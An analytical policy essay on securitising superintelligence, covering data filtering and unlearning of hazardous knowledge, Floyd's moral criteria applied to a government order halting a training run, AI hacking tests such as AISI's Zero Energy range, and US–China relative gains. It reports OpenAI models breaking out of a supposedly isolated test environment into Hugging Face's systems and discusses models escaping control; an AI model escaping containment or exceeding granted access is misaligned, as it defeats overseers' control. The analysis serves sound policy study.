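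Biology looks more promising, at least for specialised models. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a method called filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for such models. But it cites an experiment in which further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities. If a model's weights are public, anyone with the right data and enough computing power can try the same.

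Filtering is harder in a general model, because the same textbook may help a doctor and a terrorist. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that dual-use information is difficult to filter, but still considers filtering safer than relying on safeguards added after training. It suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Some evidence suggests that filtering removes more of an unwanted ability as models grow, but the models in that research had at most 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many.

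Developers can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the usual problem "concept bleeding". Hazardous and harmless science lie close together in a model's internal representations, so removing the hazardous knowledge also damages the harmless knowledge.

Another method confines the dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used it to produce two models from one training run, one with the chosen knowledge and one without. This would suit a selective policy, since the state could restrict one version and leave the other unrestricted. But the experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish and Wikipedia's biology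 articles. A user might also defeat the method by typing the missing information into the prompt.

These techniques could make narrow kinds of knowledge harder to obtain, but they offer little help with superintelligence. A superintelligent system will almost by definition be better than any human expert at virology, hacking and weapons design. If someone had filtered out a fact, the system could probably find it or work it out. The selective approach has the same difficulty with the critic's worry about rapid acceleration, which concerns the general ability to do research. A government that securitised every source of acceleration would end up controlling most frontier development, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

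*The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that governments will control the strategic applications of a dual-use technology and leave the underlying science alone. They can do this with a general model by giving approved users access that the public doesn't have, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. The model keeps all its capabilities, so this works only while the weights stay secret and the approved users don't misuse it. Someone must also choose those users, and if the government does, it gains considerable power over the companies that depend on the model.

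Rules about release and access would still not cover what happens inside a laboratory. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the incident to poor containment and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models. A selective policy could fill this gap by setting standards for how developers isolate and monitor their strongest systems. These standards would apply to an activity instead of a capability, so regulators would not have to separate a model's dangerous capabilities from the rest. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses in this way, without taking control of all biological research.

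## Moral criteria for exceptional security measures

A government that knows which parts of AI are dangerous still needs criteria for when it may use emergency powers against them. Rita Floyd, who found that American environmental securitisation in the 1990s had mainly benefited the government, offers the most systematic set in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She takes her method from just war theory, a centuries-old tradition of argument about when and how it is right to fight. She chose that model because war and securitisation both involve extraordinary and harmful measures, and because thinkers in that tradition have tried to restrain war. Her theory is meant to make securitisation rarer and less destructive, and she admits its criteria are so strict that perhaps no real case meets them.

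Floyd uses the term securitisation only when an audience accepts a claim about danger and the measures that follow are ones most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved. New emergency laws and powers count, as does sending the security services to deal with a problem they have never handled before. A product recall under an existing safety law does not count, so defending one does not require her theory.

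### The eleven criteria

Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out eleven criteria in three groups. Five concern the decision to securitise.

1. Just reason: there is an "objective existential threat", a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
2. Just referent: the thing in danger is worth defending. Human beings always are. A state is worth defending only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders.
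3. Right intention: those who securitise sincerely mean to protect the thing they named.
4. Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from the named threat counts as good.
5. Chance of success: the measures have a better chance of dealing with the threat than less harmful alternatives.

Three more apply to the measures themselves.

6. Proportionality in conduct: the measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that occasioned them.
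7. Necessity: officials judge the measures effective, choose those that cause the least overall harm, and do the protected party less harm than giving up the measures would.
8. Discrimination: officials respect a limited number of relevant human rights.

The last three concern the end.

9. Timing: just measures stop once the original threat and any related new ones are gone. Unjust measures stop immediately.
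10. Action: the government ideally announces the end in public, and drops the security language along with the measures.
11. Long-term aim: it takes restorative steps so that the emergency does not return.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her later book *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd (2024) explains that by "objective" she means objective relative to the available evidence. This is less demanding than certainty about the facts, which comes only with hindsight, if at all. A threat can also be existential without being lethal. A democracy faces an existential threat if people inside it are trying to turn it into a dictatorship, even though its territory and population would remain. By that standard, a superintelligence project that put a few people beyond the reach of courts and elections could be an existential threat even if nobody died.

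Floyd does not require legitimate authority, as most just war theorists do. Actors other than states can securitise, and she thinks the second and third criteria already exclude those who securitise for their own benefit. Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, adds that even an illegitimate government has a duty to protect its population and can in principle do so justly. A Chinese order to stop a Chinese lab would therefore face the same tests as an American order to stop an American one. She also does not require the consent of the people protected.

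### An order to halt a training run

Suppose a company is halfway through training a new model. Tests on an intermediate version suggest that the finished model could do AI research without human help, and government scientists estimate a 5% chance that it would escape control and do irreversible damage. The government invokes emergency powers, orders the company to stop training, and forbids its staff to discuss the order.

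Several criteria are fairly easy to apply. The people in danger are worth protecting. The government's intention is harder to observe, but its later conduct provides evidence. If it continues the same run in its own laboratory without better safeguards, it was probably not trying to prevent an escape. As for conduct, the government has no need to delete a half-trained model, because the company can save a copy and resume training later. The order should cover only this run, not the company's other products. The ban on discussion might reasonably protect technical details, but hiding the order's existence from courts and legislators would be much harder to defend.

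The first criterion is hard to apply because it requires a "sufficiently high probability" without giving a number, so it is unclear whether 5% would qualify. A shorter version of the criteria, printed with the interview *The ethics of securitisation*, calls for a "current" threat. The dangerous model does not exist yet, though one could argue that the process leading to it is under way, much as a flood is a current threat to a town downstream. Hydrologists can estimate the probability of a flood from records of earlier ones. No such records exist for superintelligence, so two competent teams could look at the same test results and report probabilities of 0.1% and 20%.

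Floyd's article on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) describes two ways to get such a threshold wrong. One existing proposal would let a national authority decide how much climate damage counts as existential, but Floyd objects that the authority could set the figure very low. Another would permit action only when a state was about to become uninhabitable or sink into the sea, which she considers too strict. For AI, the first mistake would let the agency that wants the power decide whether the danger is large enough, and the second would forbid a halt until the model had nearly escaped. A threshold published in advance by someone other than the agency that issues the order would reduce both problems, though scientists would still disagree about whether a particular run had crossed it.

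Proportionality turns out to be oddly weak here. Let p be the probability of disaster without the order, r the fraction of that risk the order removes, L the loss in a disaster and H the harm the order does. The order is proportionate if

p × r × L > H

If L is the death of all eight billion people, then halving a one-in-a-million risk saves 4,000 lives in expectation. That would outweigh the harm done by almost any halt, and by much harsher measures too. When extinction is possible, this criterion therefore restrains very little, and most of the restraint has to come from the first criterion. Floyd's theory can accommodate this because she holds that no other criterion can be met without a just cause, so a huge loss cannot make up for a negligible probability.

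The harm done by security measures also deserves more careful assessment than emergencies usually allow. In the interview, Floyd asks whether terrorism or counter-terrorism has done more damage to the integrity of democracy. The harms of a halt order likewise include the precedent it sets and the secrecy it brings, as well as the delay to a useful product.

Whether an order to halt a training run has a good enough chance of success depends mostly on people it does not bind. Suppose that letting the run continue on an isolated system with outside monitors would cut the risk from 5% to 3%, while a halt would cut it to 1% if nobody else were training a similar model. If a careless rival were three months behind, the halt might leave the total risk at 4%, and the less harmful alternative would be better. Whether the order is permissible could therefore depend on a foreign laboratory about which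 the government may know little. An agreement under which the rival also stopped would restore the case for halting.

### When securitising becomes a duty

A government that meets the first five criteria may securitise, but Floyd does not think it has to. In *The Duty to Secure* she argues that it becomes obliged to act only when less harmful options have been tried and failed. She calls this condition "must cause". It combines just cause, right intention and proportionality with last resort, the other just war requirement missing from her 2019 list.

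An obvious objection is that if securitising is the best thing a government can do, it should do so immediately. Floyd replies that having a choice about how to respond has moral value, and that a forecast of success is not strong enough to override that value, but evidence that the alternatives do not work is. Trying the alternatives may also reduce the threat. A government that faces ten dangers and can take emergency action against only five may find that ordinary measures have already dealt with some of them. The argument about certainty seems better than the one about choice, which is more persuasive for a person deciding whether to make a sacrifice than for a government whose citizens will suffer if it does nothing.

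Floyd argues that ordinary measures should be given as long as it takes to find out whether they work. She rejects shortening the trial because a threat is deadlier or because there is nobody to negotiate with. In an outbreak of dengue fever, rising or falling infections would show whether a measure works within days or weeks, while climate policy could take 18 months or more. If a government and its critics disagree, she wants the government to explain its reasons publicly and ask what a reasonable person would conclude from them. She also wants states to keep records of past cases as precedents.

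A state's obligation to protect people abroad can lapse if meeting it would be too great a burden, but Floyd (2024), in *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, considers the duty to people inside the state's own territory overriding. A government that is obliged to securitise must respect people's basic rights just as much as one that is only permitted to.

Superintelligence fits this scheme badly because, if the ordinary measure is containment, its failure may itself be the disaster. Floyd allows for exceptions: a state under missile attack does not have to try diplomacy first, because it already knows diplomacy is too slow. A developer or government might get comparable evidence from smaller failures. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's containment had not worked, though the damage was survivable. Several such failures, after the company had tried to fix the problem,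 would help establish a duty to halt a more dangerous run, but a single failure with an obvious remedy probably would not.

### The obligation to stop

The Copenhagen School generally prefers to return issues to ordinary politics. Wæver thought that securitisation inevitably had bad effects, including fewer choices and more power for a small elite. Floyd shares the worry but rejects the general rule, and cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case in which exceptional measures may have been right. She also doubts that issues always return to ordinary politics when security policy ends. In her research on the United States, she found that the armed forces' environmental work largely vanished from the policy agenda once the George W. Bush administration stopped treating it as a security matter.

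For Floyd, a government may keep just measures in place while a real threat persists, but must end them once the threat has gone. This requirement is stricter than the one she sets for introducing measures, since a government is usually free to choose whether to act.

It is unclear when that moment would come for a halted training run. An epidemic visibly fades, but the knowledge of how to train a dangerous model remains, and officials could describe each new model as a related threat. An order could last indefinitely without openly breaking the ninth criterion. The government could guard against this by stating from the start what would lift the order, such as a containment test checked by outside evaluators, and by having it expire on a fixed date unless officials justified it again. Restoration might mean publishing the evidence, releasing staff from the ban on discussion and paying for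 the lost computing time.

### Criticisms and replies

Many securitisation scholars dislike the idea of an objective threat. McDonald (2020), in a review of Floyd's *The Morality of Security*, predicts that the existence of objective threats will be the book's most controversial claim, because securitisation theory originally set out to explain how people give security its meaning. He also doubts that anyone can reliably identify officials' motives, and warns that criteria borrowed from just war theory might make securitisation seem normal. Floyd answers the first point well. Wæver himself accepts that real threats exist, and an official who believes immigrants are dangerous will not change course on hearing that securitisation has bad side effects; someone has to show that the danger is not there. Her answer does not settle who should judge the evidence when experts disagree, as they usually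 do about superintelligence. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, objects more broadly that the analytical version of just war theory Floyd relies on limits how far her ideas apply.

The criminologist Ian Loader, in the symposium on Floyd's book, doubts that officials would consult eleven criteria in a crisis. Floyd replies that they can have time to do so, since in Britain two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. Large training runs take weeks or months, so her reply is stronger for an order to halt one than for a response to a terrorist attack, provided the government has prepared its criteria beforehand. Loader also expects officials to deny that they are securitising anything. Floyd's reply that securitisation is a fairly conscious activity is less convincing, because a government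 that calls its early access to AI models "voluntary" can claim that there is no exceptional measure to justify.

The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objects to the fifth criterion, success, because it seems to condemn hopeless resistance, including the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Floyd replies that this misreads her, since securitisation only has to do better than the alternatives. That makes the criterion easier to satisfy than it first appears, because a halt order with a poor chance of working could pass if everything else were worse. In *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd relies on proportionality to exclude such cases, since a slim chance of success rarely justifies serious harm to bystanders, but proportionality excludes very little when extinction is at stake.

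In the most important criticism for AI, the lawyer Fiona de Londras argues that Floyd's criteria do not cover permanent security measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged every member state to change its criminal law to stop terrorist financing. That rule and many that followed were designed to be permanent, so they were never emergency measures in Floyd's sense, although they have changed people's rights more lastingly than many emergencies do. The security scholar Paul Roe similarly argues that much security policy manages dangers instead of eliminating them. Floyd concedes that such policies need their own ethics, and suggests that it would put more weight on fair procedure and public consent.

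Many proposed powers over frontier AI are standing powers of this kind, including registration, compulsory testing and government access before release. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI's risks through conventional policymaking, without routine securitisation. A government that took their advice might never issue an order that Floyd's theory covers, but it could still gain a great deal of control over AI companies through a series of ordinary-looking rules. Floyd's criteria are useful for judging a sudden halt, but her suggestion about consent matters more when control builds up gradually. The most obvious way to obtain that consent is through a legislature that can amend or repeal the rules.

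## How far AI capability turns into military power

Floyd's first criterion requires a real threat, and people who want to treat all of superintelligence as a security matter usually name a military threat. Their case combines three claims that need separate evidence: that AI can already do serious harm, that a country with better AI will have stronger armed forces, and that a lead in superintelligence would let a country defeat any rival, even a nuclear power. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the other two. For example, criminals can use a capable model to shut down a hospital without affecting the balance of power between the United States and China.

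### The harm AI can do now

The best evidence comes from hacking. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. AISI estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

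The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models had broken into it by December, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes.

Zero Energy is a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer that looks for attacks. The designers had planted a way into earlier test networks, but not into this one. The models began on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details. Their goal was to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form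 of the password, of the research section's main administrator account. The testers told them nothing else. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
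| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. One of Windows' protections was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Most importantly, no security team, human or AI, responded to what the automated protection detected. An intrusion that takes 15 hours gives an attentive team plenty of time to notice, and the networks that matter most in a war ought to have such a team.

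Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, draws a similar conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, because many are less secure than the simulated network.

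Attacks outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI had helped the attackers who disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

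The danger to cryptography is harder to judge from outside. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any working system. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers developed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their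 own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

They had told the American government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that, in a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices denied that recent AI advances were an immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. But the NSA also called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible if the agencies expect the danger to grow over months or years. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British officials confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned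 algorithms now in use.

According to The New York Times, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the agency did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request. The companies seem to be continuing, on the grounds that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Without details of the weaknesses, outside cryptographers cannot check how much damage an attacker could do.

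Evidence about biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because a person can know the steps of an experiment and still fail to carry them out. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and models have improved greatly since the middle of 2025. Trained biologists might also gain more than novices from the same advice.

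AI can already do serious harm through hacking, and it may soon be able to do so through cryptography. Repeating the Zero Energy test from outside the network, against an active security team, would show whether the hacking result holds under those conditions. For biology, the most useful evidence would be another laboratory trial with current models, preferably including people with some training.

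### Limited wars and military superiority

The 2025 critic who wanted to securitise only parts of AI also attacked the military argument, saying that technology rarely decides wars because most wars are limited. A government commits some of its resources to a political aim and gives up when the aim no longer seems worth the money and lives. Political will then matters more than better weapons. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and American forces had better technology in every field. The United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war but withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. The United States could probably have won a total war, with no limit on money or casualties, but chose not to fight one.

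Total wars, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, are much rarer. The critic therefore thought it unwise to develop AI mainly for a total war with China. Doing so would suggest aggressive intentions and might help cause the war. The critic preferred defensive systems and a broad manufacturing base that could adapt to different kinds of conflict.

Afghanistan is a poor test of whether better technology, including AI, makes armed forces stronger. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001 but failed to build a government that could survive without them. The war shows that a stronger army may not achieve its government's political aims, a useful warning for anyone who expects superintelligence to settle every dispute.

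Total war also matters despite being rare. Governments maintain nuclear weapons for a war they hope never to fight, and a government that would probably lose such a war may have to make concessions in peacetime. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a contest with China in which each side might think its survival was at stake, and the constraints that limited the American effort in Afghanistan would then be much weaker. The critic's warning about provoking China still applies, but it concerns the danger of seeking military superiority, not whether AI could provide it.

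Superintelligence might also make victory so easy that even a half-hearted effort would succeed. The critic considered this objection and replied that nobody should be very confident of it, and that the economic benefits of AI would have much of the same effect anyway. During the Cold War neither superpower gained an overwhelming military advantage, but the richer United States could support allies, build weapons and fight proxy wars with less strain at home than the Soviet Union. On this reasoning, a lead in AI does produce military strength, because it makes a country richer and wealth makes war easier to sustain. But that strength would come slowly and through the whole economy, so ordinary industrial policy might serve the armed forces as well as a secret project would.

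Hacking is the most likely exception. At the median cost in the Zero Energy test, 10,000 intrusions would cost about $1.7 million in model fees. Real targets would vary and some would defend themselves, so the cost could be far higher, but states could still attack many more networks than their human hackers could handle. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but that it is unlikely to change their aims.

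Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) finds meaningful offensive ability in both American and Chinese models. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in its advice that the United States pursue "overmatch" in this field, but its finding about Chinese models agrees with the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

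A country with better AI will therefore probably gain some military advantage, first in hacking and intelligence, but the size of that advantage is unknown. A conflict between two countries of similar strength that differed mainly in the quality of their AI would be much better evidence than Afghanistan. Large military exercises could provide some evidence sooner. If units with last year's models performed about as well as units with the newest ones, a lead of a few months would matter little on the battlefield.

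### The size of the American lead

The United States is well ahead in computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated in November that one of China's largest AI datacentres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is limited by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, its best ones use more energy for the same work, and American export controls restrict the alternatives. The 7% figure compares two sites, not the two countries' total computing power. The gap between the largest sites still matters, because a very large training run needs a great deal of computing in one place, or in several well-connected places.

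The gap between models is much smaller. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expects open models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among them on an independent index on 3 December. The open-weight lag is a reasonable guide to China's position, but the United States and China may both have stronger private models. The cryptographic discoveries came from unreleased American models, and a Chinese laboratory could have made similar progress without announcing it.

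How much a lag of several months matters depends on the speed of progress. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If a rival is g months behind and the length doubles every d months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

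2^(g/d)

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, a lead of four to six months lets the leader's AI complete tasks about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 16 to 64 times as long. Automated AI research could therefore make a short lead much more valuable, as Aschenbrenner expects, unless the rival soon automated its own research and caught up.

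Even a modest difference in capability between two models can be decisive against a particular target. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a less absolute difference on a wider set of 226 hacking problems, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34. A state with the newer model might have a few months when it could enter some networks that its rivals could not. That would be valuable to an intelligence agency, but far from enough to win a war against China.

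### What a decisive lead would require

A lead in superintelligence would be decisive only if it were large, the leader turned it into working weapons before rivals caught up, and those rivals had no cheap way to cancel the advantage.

The United States alone possessed a revolutionary weapon from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. The Soviet Union still refused the terms of the Baruch Plan and blockaded West Berlin during those years. American leaders had few bombs for much of that period and no wish to start another world war. A superintelligent system might end such a shortage by designing better factories as well as better weapons. It would not necessarily make leaders more willing to fight, since a government able to conquer its rival may still be unwilling to kill millions of people.

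The time needed to turn research into weapons would vary widely by field. A new hacking technique may be ready to use within hours. New missiles, drones or submarine detectors need materials, production lines, testing and trained crews. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build the factories, but the first robots would have to come from existing factories. If producing the weapons took five years, a six-month lead in research would usually disappear before they were ready. If AI shortened production to a few months, the lead might last until they were ready.

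The most important counter is nuclear retaliation. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers, and an American attack could destroy each one independently with probability q. The chance of destroying them all would be q^100, or about 37% if q were 99%. To be 99% sure that none survived, the attacker would need q to be about 99.99%.

The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. A cyberattack on the command system might disable all of them at once, so hacking and codebreaking matter more to this argument than better bombs. But the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real arsenal, and if it failed, the attacker could lose several cities. A rival that feared such an attack could also build more launchers and decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or let local commanders launch without orders. These countermeasures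 are cheaper than a superintelligence project, though the last would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

The cryptographic weaknesses show how a counter can work. A state that kept them secret might have read its rivals' messages for years. Once the companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed, everyone had a reason to replace the affected algorithms with the new standards, which were already available. Those standards may also have flaws. At the end of November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, though specialists think it falls far short of breaking either. Replacement is also slow, and it does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied.

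Forecasts of AI progress vary too much to settle how large the lead will be. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but changed position mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The forecasts describe slightly different events but still differ widely.

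If Patel is right, China may not have time to close the gap in computing power, so the current American advantage could matter a great deal. If Erdil's median date is right, China would have about 14 years to improve its chips, and comparing datacentres in 2026 would be of little use in predicting who would be ahead. The military argument is therefore much stronger if timelines are short. Even then, the lead might be short, since several laboratories could reach superintelligence within months of one another.

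*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop for about 30 Canadian officials, researchers and industry representatives. In one scenario there is a single controllable superintelligence, and the main danger is global tyranny. In another there are two or more, and the danger is an extremely fast and destructive war. The paper also considers superintelligence that nobody can control. Only the scenario with a single controllable system fits the claim that a lead would be decisive. The workshop's organisers chose the scenarios to explore neglected risks and did not estimate their probabilities, so the scenarios are not evidence about which outcome is most likely.

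The claim would become much more plausible if one laboratory automated its research and then kept pulling further ahead of its closest competitors, especially if AI-designed weapons also went from design to use in months. A reliable method of tracking every missile submarine would matter even more, but a government that had one would probably hide it. Outsiders can more easily observe the gap between models. If Chinese models still arrived within about six months of American ones after both countries had automated their AI research, a decisive American lead would look unlikely.

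## Which gains from AI are shared and which come at a rival's expense

A decisive military lead would help one country only by weakening the others, but most of the benefits people expect from AI don't come at another country's expense. A new cancer drug works as well in Shanghai as in Boston, whoever discovered it. For this reason, the 2025 critic who wanted to treat only parts of AI as a security matter suspected that an economic view of superintelligence would have been better from the start. Whether that is right depends on how much of AI's value rivals can share, and on whether a government should worry about a deal that enriches its own country but enriches a rival more.

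### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off it is than it would be without the deal. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than a rival does. If trade in AI services made the United States $10 billion richer and China $14 billion richer, both would gain in absolute terms, but the United States would lose $4 billion relative to China.

Two schools of international relations disagree about which comparison governments make. Liberal institutionalists think states mostly pursue absolute gains, so institutions that discourage cheating can get them to cooperate. Realists reply that nobody stands above states to protect them, and that a partner who gains more today may use the difference against them later. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued the realist case and proposed a formula:

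U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. Four cases show how the formula works, assuming a state accepts a deal when U is positive and refuses when U is negative.

| Own gain (V) | Rival's gain (W) | Value of the deal (U) | Decision |
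|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 10 − 4k | Refuse once k exceeds 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Accept at any k |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | Refuse at any k |
| −5 | −10 | −5 + 5k | Accept once k exceeds 1 |

An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm rival states equally, so no degree of rivalry makes it worth accepting. But a state that cares enough about the gap between itself and its rival will accept a loss if the rival loses more. Export controls that stop American chipmakers from selling to their Chinese customers are a mild example.

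Grieco wrote that a state will refuse to cooperate if it believes its partner will gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula does not imply this. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, and k, its sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7, then its utility U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is positive, the state accepts. Lieshout counts this as a defect because it contradicts what Grieco meant, but it makes the formula more realistic, since governments do sign trade agreements from which their partners gain more.

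The formula's other, more serious fault is that it compares a deal with zero, whereas a government should compare it with what will happen without the deal. In Lieshout's example, a state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, and still join because a common enemy would destroy it if it stayed out. Agreements on AI safety could work the same way. Suppose the United States and China each expect to lose 50 if they do not agree on how to contain dangerous systems, and that an agreement would bring the United States 10 and China 14. The United States should then sign unless k exceeds 15. Comparing the agreement with zero would wrongly put that limit at 2.5.

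### When a gap becomes dangerous

Grieco's formula takes k as given. Powell (1991) tried to explain it with a simple game in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. He found that states that want only absolute gains will still act as though they feared a rival's relative gains if the rival can use a temporary advantage to attack profitably. If a war would lose the attacker more than it gained, the rival can do little harm with its advantage, and the states can cooperate.

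Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its rival 14, but also makes the rival strong enough to seize wealth worth 20 from the first state. If war would cost the rival 30, it will not attack, and the weaker state keeps its 10. If war would cost only 5, the rival will attack and the weaker state will lose 10 overall, so it should have refused the deal. The weaker state wants the same thing in both cases, but its decision changes because war costs the rival less.

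Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive. Powell's reasoning implies that each country can tolerate a large economic gap while it can still retaliate, but would have to worry about much smaller gaps if superintelligence could take that ability away. This explains why people who disagree about superintelligence as a weapon also disagree about trade.

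*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a note for politics students, treats everything worth fighting over as divisible, and any division as zero-sum, because a larger share for one side leaves less for the other. This is true of prices, since when an American lab sells a foreign company access to its AI, every extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller. But both may still be better off than without the trade, and a government deciding whether to allow the sale needs to know that too.

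*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that concern about relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more. For example, if a third state takes no part in the deal worth 10 and 14, the first state falls 4 behind its partner but moves 10 ahead of the outsider. If it cares equally about both, the average gap is 3 in its favour, so U becomes 10 + 3k and it accepts the deal at any k.

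Snidal accepted that the concern could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, and AI is close to that situation. If the United States gave China 90% of its attention and the outsider 10%, the average gap would be 2.6 against the United States, and it would refuse once k passed about 3.8. That threshold is not much higher than the 2.5 when China is the only rival.

Mosher (2003) objects in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that states compare gains in percentage terms. If an economy of 50 gains 7 while an economy of 100 gains 10, the gap grows from 50 to 53, but the smaller economy has grown faster and is catching up in percentage terms. Mosher finds that, on this assumption, adding more states often does not weaken concern about relative gains. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the models in *The Relative-Gains Problem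 for International Cooperation*. Grieco accused Snidal of assuming the realist problem away, and Snidal replied with a further proof. Grieco considered Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to fear a gap.

Powell's model is more useful for AI than Snidal's because two countries lead the field and AI might change how damaging a war between them would be.

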